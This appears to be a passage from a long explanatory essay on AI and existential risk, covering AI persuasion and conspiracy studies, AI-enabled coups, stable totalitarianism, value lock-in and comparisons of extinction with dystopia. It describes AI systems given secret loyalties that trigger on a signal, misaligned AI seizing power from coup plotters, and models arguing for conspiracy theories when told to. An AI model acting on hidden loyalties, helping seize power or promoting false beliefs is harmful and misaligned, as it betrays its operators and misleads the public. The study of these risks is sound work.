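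The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that a covert argument moved the people who did receive one by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were much shorter, and users rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it.

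The two studies are consistent if persuasion has two steps, which *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls "receive" and "accept". Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss politics with AI, so every participant received the message. In ordinary use, few people start such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. So although AI is very persuasive when people discuss politics with it, secretly instructing a popular chatbot looks like a poor way to change a nation's political views. The greater danger may lie where long political conversations already happen, as when a campaign exchanges messages with voters or a minister spends an hour a day discussing policy with an AI adviser.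 Neither study tested ministers or their staff.

A 1-point shift could still decide a close election. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew, so multiplying it into 6 or 7 points a year would be a mistake. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, or have it argue more forcefully and accept that some users would leave.

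Labelling AI-generated content may not offer much protection. In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label (reported in Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*).

### When AI corrects false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI argue against it. In the newer of their two experiments, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, and 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it. Average confidence fell by only 1.4 points among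 people who talked to the AI about something else.

To find out why this worked, the researchers removed one feature of the conversation at a time. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a moderate one. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The method also worked on people with little trust in AI, which suggests that people who distrust AI can still respond to evidence.

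Other studies have found similar effects. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. AI conversations reduced their confidence in those claims, and the strongest believers changed the most. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction in antisemitic beliefs.

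An AI can promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it can debunk one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a theory and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Compared with people who heard the case against the theory, those who heard the case for it rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. Increased trust in AI after it has promoted a conspiracy theory is the opposite of general distrust, and arguably worse.

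The developer's choices made a large difference. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and debunked almost as well as before. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. Correcting people right after the conversation brought belief below its starting level, but a real propagandist would not do this.

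Public chatbots have a mixed record of correcting misinformation. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models when it asked about fake content circulating online, even after it had published corrections.

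The evidence is weakest on general distrust, which none of these experiments tried to create. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the nearest result. Conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but never made them more confident. Lower confidence is an improvement in people who were overconfident, but if it spread to well-supported beliefs, it would look like the start of the helplessness that Grey and Segerie describe.

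### Whether the damage would be existential

A permanent loss of the ability to find the truth could be an existential catastrophe in itself. People who could never discover their mistakes could not correct a cruel law or a false theory of medicine, so humanity would lose most of what it might have achieved. The main reason to think the loss might last is that, unlike a power cut, it could go unnoticed. Grey and Segerie also point out that once people distrust fact-checkers, corrections stop working when people need them most. They imagine scientific papers citing one another's fabricated data until later researchers have no sound results to build on.

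However, many false beliefs have consequences that give people a reason to correct them. A farmer who follows bad advice about seed can lose the crop, and an army with inaccurate maps can lose battles. Most people in the past had far worse information than people do today, yet societies that burned witches later developed modern science. AI could also speed up a recovery by debunking conspiracy theories. For the damage to be permanent, something would have to keep blocking these corrections everywhere. A world government that controlled every AI system might do this, but the catastrophe would then be a lasting tyranny, maintained partly through false beliefs.

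There is a stronger case for treating the loss of a society's ability to tell what is true mainly as a condition that makes other catastrophes harder to prevent. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so people have to recognise the danger from evidence and argument before it happens. Forged evidence and general distrust would damage this kind of reasoning most. During an outbreak of an engineered disease, for example, people might dismiss a genuine warning as fake and refuse to isolate. Voters who were slowly losing power to machines might never agree that it was happening. Grey and Segerie similarly warn that a fractured society would struggle to discuss how to reduce the risks from AI.

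Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone releases a pathogen capable of ending civilisation, and a well-informed society would contain it 95% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If confusion and distrust cut the chance of containment to 80%, the risk rises to 0.4%, even though false beliefs kill no one directly. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much misinformation would weaken a society's response. AI could also improve that response if most people had an honest system that could explain the evidence and answer their doubts, since they might then recognise a real warning sooner than they would now.

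## Could AI make one group's rule or one set of values permanent?

A false belief could last forever if the government that spread it controlled every source of correction and nobody could remove that government. No government has managed this. Rulers have always depended on people who could turn against them, and every regime so far has eventually fallen or changed. AI might free rulers from that dependence, but a group that used AI to seize a country might still lose control of it two decades later.

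### How a few people could seize a state

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB, but an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers and officials can often stop a seizure of power by disobeying their leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy.

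Suppose a coup will succeed only if 20 commanders cooperate, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1%. If the plotters can replace 15 of them with obedient AI systems, the chance rises to about 33%. Real coups succeed more often than this calculation suggests, because officers watch one another and tend to join whichever side they expect to win, but replacing officers with AI would still leave fewer people who might refuse.

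Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would increase the risk. In one, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. He might justify this as more efficient, since drones that wait for a committee's approval are slow. Each new unit would replace people who had sworn an oath to the constitution.

The leaders of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into their systems. An army might buy robots that passed every security test and behaved normally for years, until their makers used them in a coup. The robots would then be acting against the army that operated them, as their makers intended.

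Finally, a few people at a company or in a government could have exclusive access to AI that far surpassed everyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could start without an army and use the AI to gain money, allies and secrets until they were strong enough to take power. If AI progress were as fast as Karnofsky imagines, a lead of a few months could be enough.

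AI could also help existing rulers. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in his lecture notes on dictatorship that almost all dictators have had to share power in practice, because one who ignored other powerful people risked a coup. A dictator could stop sharing power if machines that reliably obeyed orders replaced all the guards, spies and tax collectors.

### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers make and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. If the army and the police bought their drones from different companies, for example, a secret loyalty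 in one company's systems could not give someone control of both fleets.

A rule that AI systems must refuse illegal orders would be hard to apply in a coup, because coups often happen when people disagree about what is legal. Suppose two candidates claim to have won an election, and each orders the army's AI systems to arrest the other. The systems could help the sitting president steal the election if they obeyed him, or leave the rightful winner defenceless if they obeyed nobody. Someone has to decide in advance which court or assembly settles such disputes, and anyone plotting a coup would then try to take control of that body.

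Audits can prove that an AI has a hidden loyalty, but they can miss one that only a particular signal would trigger. The people most able to stage a coup are also the ones who would have to order the audits and accept limits on their own power. They might still agree while none of them knows who will have the strongest AI, because without these safeguards each would risk becoming the victim of someone else's coup.

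A coup might also be harder than the argument suggests. Where an army still consists mostly of people, factories would need years to build enough robots to replace them, and generals, judges and legislators would have time to notice who controlled the robots. Opponents of the coup might also have capable AI. The danger is therefore greatest where automation comes quickly and one group controls most of it.

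The plotters must also be able to trust their AI systems. In a LessWrong comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that a group attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters could not easily use people to keep the AI under control. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead and lose control of the country to the AI.

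### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

A totalitarian regime tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives. In extracts from *The Totalitarian Threat* (Econlib 2005), his chapter in a 2008 book, Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

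Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can outlive its founder only if its new leaders believe in it as firmly as he did. If the regime has freer and richer neighbours, it must let its future leaders learn from them to avoid falling behind, but what they see abroad weakens their faith in the system. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technologies are those that help to solve this problem of succession, and that the most dangerous political change is a move towards world government, which would leave no neighbours to learn from. He estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand (reproduced in Econlib, 2008). He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and he made it long before modern AI.

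Ageing may matter less than Caplan's account implies. The researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first. But Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, so the average for all dictators may not hold for totalitarian ones. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists popular resistance as another common cause of collapse, alongside war and failed succession.

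A regime would need a very low yearly risk of collapse to become permanent. If it has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has about an even chance of surviving for 69 years, but only a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it must reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,400, and to last a million years with the same odds, to about 1 in 1.4 million. Better surveillance or a longer-lived dictator would not lower the risk that far alone. AI would have to remove nearly every way in which regimes fall and keep them all from coming back.

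### The argument that a regime could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that this is possible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They make a claim about what such AI would make feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it. Their argument has five premises:

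1. A regime can store a detailed record of its values without losing any of it.
2. AI systems can work out what those values require in situations the founders never imagined. This assumes that the systems interpret the values honestly, which is part of solving alignment.
3. People can build AI systems that faithfully carry out the values. This assumes that alignment has been solved.
4. The systems will remain faithful as they learn and as the world changes. This assumes that alignment lasts.
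5. No rebellion, rival or natural disaster can destroy a regime that already dominates the world. This assumes an unlimited supply of loyal systems, and so depends on alignment too.

Storing a regime's values is the easiest part of making them permanent. Writing has preserved the Bible for many centuries, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think of a new technology. A regime could instead preserve an entire artificial mind that had spent years discussing the founders' values with them. To guard against damage, it would keep several copies and, wherever they differed, use the version found in most of them. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect the information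 from fires and earthquakes.

A perfect record would not settle every question. Suppose the founders told the regime to preserve democracy, and 500 years later people learn to copy their minds. An AI judge would then have to decide whether each copy gets a vote. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the judge in its original state, explaining the new situation, and asking for a ruling. Because the explanation could bias the answer, the regime could start many copies of the judge, give them the evidence in different orders, and compare their rulings. If the judges still disagreed, the regime could choose whichever option seemed least likely to do serious harm and prevent its systems from considering the question in future.

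Building faithful systems requires a solution to alignment, but an easier one than most developers need. Human-level systems would be enough, so the regime would not have to control anything much more intelligent than its founders. Its systems could be slow and expensive to check, because a regime without rivals could ban faster and cheaper ones. They would also only need to share the founders' values approximately. Finnveden and colleagues think people could probably solve this version of the problem with enough time and money. If people never do, the more likely outcome is that misaligned AI controls the world. Progress in alignment would therefore reduce that danger but make a permanent human dictatorship more feasible.

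The regime would find it harder to guarantee that its AI systems stay faithful. An AI police chief might learn from experience and come to doubt the government, as a human one might. The regime could reset its systems often, have less experienced copies supervise the others, and have copies decide important matters by majority vote. Voting works well against random errors, but a thousand copies of one system might all be convinced by the same argument against the regime. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out every source of drift, but suggest a regime that was frightened enough could forbid philosophy and, if necessary, stop all technological and social change.

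The regime must also survive its enemies, which might mean using AI to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI watch one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold in a decade. After a hundredfold fall, watching everyone would cost $7 trillion a year, and a world with AGI would probably also be much richer. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for space.

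Natural disasters matter more over such long periods. Ord put the chance of a natural existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that chance stayed the same in every later century, the chance of at least one such catastrophe over a million years would be about 63%. But machines do not catch human diseases, and with nuclear power or stored energy they could keep running if volcanic dust blocked the sun for several years. A regime run by machines could outlast disasters that would kill most of its subjects.

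Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and external threats solid but are less certain of those about loyalty. They are most confident that a society could stay on Earth for millions of years and barely change. A society that lasted for trillions of years would have to travel through space and might meet stronger aliens.

### A world with one highest authority

The premise about external threats describes a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that everyone helps to enforce. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth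 will eventually form one.

A singleton could prevent arms races and stop a small group from using new technology to dominate everyone else. But Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would lack the protections that exist in a world of many countries. When one of many countries adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run places. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different kinds of society within it.

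A singleton, or single highest authority, does not by itself lock anything in. A world republic could have a new government with new values every five years. *What is lock-in?*, which compares definitions of the term, reports that Riedel's definition requires both a singleton run by AGI and values that never change. Lock-in can also happen without a central authority. If groups of settlers left for distant parts of space and could never again coordinate, humanity would permanently lose the option of a common government.

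### Splits, rivals and changing circumstances

Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because lock-in might be possible. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but they assume a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A coup would normally give its leaders control of only one country. To lock in the whole world's future, they would then have to defeat, absorb or win over every other major power, some of which have nuclear weapons.

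As long as a free country remained, a locked-in one would still face invasion and the outside influences that Caplan describes. Loyal AI would make those influences less dangerous, since AI border guards would stay loyal even if a neighbouring country were richer. But a country that had stopped research to protect its values could fall behind militarily. A lasting national tyranny is therefore much easier to imagine than a permanent global one. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons among the technologies that could make such a regime stable, but considers this outcome less likely than some other global catastrophes.

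The rulers may also disagree among themselves. Five generals who seized power together might want different religions, heirs and economic policies. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people in this position could negotiate a compromise and build AI systems to enforce it, so that nobody could break it later. But each general would have to trust whoever built the systems, because the secret loyalties that could make a coup possible could also be built into these systems to favor one general over the others.

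Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could become entrenched in stages, without anyone choosing permanence at the start. They accept that almost nobody might choose to create an institution they could not later change. A dictator of 40, for example, may expect to know better at 70. But he might still build enough stability to survive the next few decades, which would feel urgent if AI were making wars and inventions happen much faster. He could then extend the regime's expected life to centuries with relatively little extra effort, and his successors could extend it further.

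Changing circumstances have undermined many earlier systems of values. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human evolution would have a similar effect. Natural selection would change the preferences of both rulers and subjects over thousands of generations, and the chances of inheritance would usually ruin a dynasty much sooner. The post makes an exception for AI rulers that do not evolve. A commenter adds that technology could move much faster than evolution, for example if a world government used genetic engineering to make people more docile.

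A regime could try to avoid such changes by stopping all research, though it would then be less prepared for anything it had not foreseen. It might also never learn how to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable, but that is about a billion years away. These objections are good reasons to think a permanent world regime is unlikely. They are weaker reasons to think it is impossible, because most of them depend on human rulers, human supporters or surviving rivals, and a regime could eliminate all three.

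### Lock-in that nobody intends

Beliefs might also become permanent without anyone imposing them. Developers train language models on what people write and which answers they prefer. The models then influence what people think, and so shape the data that developers use to train new models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. This could happen even if every model does what its developer intended.

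They first studied the idea with a mathematical model in which a group of people want to estimate a quantity, such as how well a medicine works. Each person keeps making imperfect measurements and also consults an AI, whose answer combines what everyone currently believes. A user treats this answer as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns from her strengthened belief and passes it on to everyone else.

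Whether these echoes fade or grow depends on the number

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

where N is the number of participants, including the AI. λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person's reported belief and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI's, with 1 meaning as much as their own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old opinion by this number. If it is 0.9, the opinion's echo has less than 1% of its original weight after 50 trips, and new measurements gradually lead the group to the truth. If it is 1.1, the echo has about 117 times its original weight, and new measurements hardly count. With 100 people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold.

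The proof shows only that a group above the threshold will never settle on exactly the right answer. If the early measurements average close to the truth, the group may become permanently confident in an answer that is only slightly wrong. The model also assumes that people never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking or AI abilities that do not come from human opinion could counteract the loop.

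They then ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played people with opinions on four questions from an online debating forum. One question was whether population decline would be good for future young people. Another copy played an expert who summarized everyone's opinions, and each agent then updated its view. On all four questions, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result held across eight runs.

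These simulations show how the loop could work, but they are weak evidence of how strong it is among real people. Qiu and colleagues told the agents how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence from the outside world. The same model also played every agent, so any bias in it could have pushed the whole group in one direction. A hundred people with different jobs, friends and religions would probably be harder to bring to a single view.

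Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. After removing nearly 98,000 that looked automated, they measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5, the older model. They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences on users change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study.

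The results were weaker when Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between individuals. All six measures of variety fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers say they do not know why the declines happened and call their evidence preliminary. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The study also measured which ideas people mentioned, and two people can mention the same idea while disagreeing about it.

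A loss of variety is still far from permanent lock-in, because people can switch to another AI system and developers can change how they train their models. Moral beliefs may be more vulnerable to lock-in than factual ones, because a moral mistake, such as accepting cruelty to some group, does not necessarily cause practical failures, such as poor harvests, that would reveal it. If nearly everyone consulted AI systems trained on the same moral opinions, a shared moral mistake could last much longer than a factual one.

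### Permanent rules worth having

Some features of society may deserve to be permanent. Many people would welcome a guarantee that slavery could never return, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that basic human rights might be worth protecting for a very long time. A ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation would do little good if it lapsed after 50 years. Some stability may even be necessary to prevent a worse kind of lock-in. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone establishes a permanent tyranny, the chance that it happens within a thousand years is about 63%, so only a lasting safeguard could keep the long-run risk low.

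Permanent rules are hard to write because the people writing them cannot foresee the world they will apply to. A ban on slavery that protected only humans would allow companies to own conscious digital minds, and a perfectly obedient enforcer might preserve that gap for ever. A very broad ban could stop people from using machines that feel nothing. Past generations were also confident about moral views that most people now reject. If governments in 1700 could have made their laws permanent, many would have protected slavery for ever.

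A narrow ban removes one option, so it limits later generations far less than a complete moral code, which leaves them almost no choice. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to have an institution that blocked all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could then never abolish elections but could use them to change almost anything else. Even this would require an enforcer that nobody could overthrow, and a small group that captured it would have much of what they needed to lock in their own rule.

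### When an acceptable future is still a loss

A permanent order can be an existential catastrophe without being cruel. Suppose a world government gives everyone food, medicine and ample leisure, but forbids them to question its founding beliefs or settle beyond Earth. Few people suffer and most approve. Martin would call this a non-anthropocentric disaster. The citizens cannot find out whether their society is making a serious moral mistake, and they could not correct it if they did.

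If potential means expected value, as Greaves argues, the loss from lock-in depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the future would otherwise have an equal chance of being worth 100 or 20, an average of 60. Making a society worth 40 permanent would lose a third of that expected value, even though 40 is better than the worse outcome. Bostrom's definition gives no exact threshold for a drastic loss, so whether losing a third counts as existential is a matter of judgement.

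If the better future had only a 10% chance, the average would be 28, and making the society worth 40 permanent would be an improvement. A group that distrusted everyone else's judgement could use this calculation to justify imposing its own values for ever. It would have to be right about the alternatives as well as its values, and nobody could reverse the decision if it was wrong about either.

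## How can extinction be compared with a permanent dystopia or decline?

An engineered plague and a permanent dictatorship would both make the future less valuable than it could have been. We cannot tell which is worse from death tolls alone, because the dictatorship might kill hardly anyone. Philosophers have instead used the loss of future value to sort existential catastrophes and compare how bad they would be, though the results depend heavily on what one thinks makes a future good.

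### Bostrom's four classes and Ord's three

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope and severity correspond to scope and intensity in his 2002 definition, but an existential risk now has to be "crushing", meaning it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Probability is how likely a reasonable observer would consider the disaster to be, given current evidence.

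Bostrom then sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach maturity. Civilisation may collapse for good, collapse and recover over and over, or simply stop advancing.
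- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and can never put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good condition and later loses its prospects, perhaps to hostile aliens.

Bostrom thinks people today can ignore subsequent ruination in practice, because they can influence it only by avoiding the other classes of existential risk. Whether a civilisation has gone extinct or stagnated is a question of fact, but calling a rich civilisation a flawed realisation requires a judgement about what it should have achieved.

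Ord classifies existential catastrophes as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia, regardless of the technology involved. He divides dystopias by who wants them. A tyrant may force one on everyone else, competition may produce one that nobody wants, or most people may be content with a future that has lost nearly everything of value.

Both schemes classify outcomes, so one AI hazard can fall into several classes:

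| Hazard | Bostrom's class | Ord's class |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Extinction, or stagnation after a collapse | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse |
| Enfeeblement | Flawed realisation if machines keep advancing, otherwise stagnation | Dystopia, probably one that nobody chose |
| Eroded epistemics | Stagnation if people can no longer do science | Dystopia |
| Concentration of power | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if the rulers stop research | Enforced dystopia |
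| Value lock-in | Flawed realisation, or stagnation if the rules forbid progress | Enforced or desired dystopia |

In Bostrom's scheme, a dictator who banned research to protect his rule would cause stagnation, while one who kept developing better technology would cause a flawed realisation. Ord would call both regimes dystopias. Bostrom's flawed realisations also include futures in which humanity briefly uses mature technology well, before competition among machine intelligences gradually erodes the gains. This decline resembles gradual disempowerment, except that it begins after humanity has done well.

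Bostrom considers his classes of existential risk comparably serious because any of them could destroy an enormous amount of value. This judgement is too rough for choosing between reducing a small risk of extinction and reducing a larger risk of tyranny.

### Calculating the expected loss

A simple way to compare such risks is to multiply how likely each outcome is by how much it would destroy:

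Expected loss = probability × share of the future's value lost

Suppose the best future is worth 1 and humanity will achieve it unless something goes wrong. Extinction has a 1% chance and would destroy all of this value. Lock-in has a 5% chance and would destroy 40% of it. Enfeeblement has a 20% chance but is permanent in only a quarter of cases, in which it would destroy 10% of the value. If the future is very long, even a century of temporary enfeeblement would destroy almost none of its value, so we can leave temporary cases out of the calculation.

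| Outcome | Chance of a permanent loss | Share of value lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Lock-in | 5% | 40% | 0.02 |
| Enfeeblement | 5% | 10% | 0.005 |
| Lock-in, if it keeps 90% of the value | 5% | 10% | 0.005 |
| Lock-in, if it is worse than nothing (−50%) | 5% | 150% | 0.075 |

On the original numbers, lock-in is twice as serious as extinction, and enfeeblement is half as serious. If lock-in destroys 20% of the value, it is as serious as extinction. If it destroys only 10%, it is as serious as enfeeblement, and extinction becomes the most serious. If the locked-in world is so miserable that an empty universe would be better, lock-in becomes 7.5 times as serious as extinction. The probability of lock-in is 5% in every case, and only the judgement of how good life would be under it changes.

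The label "existential" does not determine which risk deserves more attention. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that would destroy a large fraction of the expected value that extinction would destroy. She suggests 90% might be a suitable fraction, though 50% would also be reasonable. Under either threshold, a lock-in that destroys 40% of the future's value is not an existential catastrophe, yet it has the largest expected loss in the original example.

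Errors in very small probabilities can also change how hazards rank. Suppose an analysis finds a 1 in a million chance that some weapon would cause extinction, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of extinction would be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Bostrom argues that this often happens with unlikely disasters involving new technology, so a small published estimate may be a poor reason to rank extinction last.

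### How moral views change the order

On the total view, the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10 million billion people could live lives of normal length. The 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that number. On this estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Settlements in space or conscious digital minds would make the figure far larger.

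On the total view, almost all of the loss from extinction therefore consists of happy people who never get to live. The size of that loss depends on whether they would in fact be happy. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on whether humanity's survival would be good, and how good. The total view also makes lock-in very serious, since a regime that made each of those lives 40% worse would destroy 40% of the value.

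Other philosophers count only the wellbeing of people who will exist anyway, and see no loss in a happy person never being born. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* describes this as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Extinction would still be terrible for those who died, but if today's 8 billion people are the only victims, its expected loss in the example falls to less than a millionth of what it was on the total view. The expected loss from lock-in could stay the same, because billions of people would live under the regime.

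This conclusion requires treating future people as a group who will exist anyway, whoever they turn out to be. A permanent regime would soon affect who has children with whom, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Those who count only particular people might then say that the regime makes nobody born under it worse off. On this view, most of the harm falls on people alive today. Extinction would take the rest of their lives, while a comfortable lock-in might harm them very little, so extinction could again be the most serious outcome.

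The collapse of civilisation is also hard to rank on such views. Ord has suggested that even people who see no intrinsic value in creating future generations would probably want to prevent a collapse. Aird (2021) replies in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* that this overstates the agreement. Some people think there is a strong reason to avoid creating miserable lives but no similar reason to create happy ones. Their concern about a collapse would depend on how bad they expected the survivors' lives to be.

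Giving priority to preventing suffering can reverse the ranking. Suppose a free future would contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. If the two count equally, the future is worth 95 and extinction would be a great loss. If each unit of suffering counts for as much as 30 units of happiness, the future is worth −50 and extinction would be the better outcome. Extinction becomes better once the weight on suffering exceeds 20. On this view, the most serious hazard would be a lock-in that created suffering on a vast scale. Grey and Segerie describe trillions of conscious digital minds working in terrible conditions, perhaps because someone found it efficient.

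Even someone who accepts this calculation has strong reasons to oppose causing extinction. Killing people is wrong on nearly every moral view, whatever the sum of happiness and suffering, and a failed attempt could leave survivors in a ruined world with far more suffering than before. The calculation is a better reason to work on preventing cruel futures than to stop protecting people from pandemics.

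Greaves points out that people who don't think early extinction would be enormously bad can still find the concept of existential catastrophe useful, and would probably apply it to a permanent totalitarian takeover. But they would need a benchmark other than extinction.

Some moral views don't depend on adding up wellbeing. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes science, art and the search for a more just society. Extinction would end this project, and so would a regime that forbade new ideas, even if everyone were comfortable. Enfeeblement might also be more serious on a view like this than the 10% loss in the example suggests, because people who could no longer direct their own future would no longer be the ones carrying on the project.

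### Whether a mediocre future is worse than an early end

The expected-loss example assumed that humanity would achieve the best possible future unless something went wrong. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this is very unlikely, and that humanity may have more to lose from a mediocre future than from dying out early. He separates Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Flourishing, which means improving the future that follows. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express this as a product:

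Expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. MacAskill gives an example in which S is 80% and F is 10% of the value of the best feasible future, figures he says are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then S times F, or 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation achieved the best feasible future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

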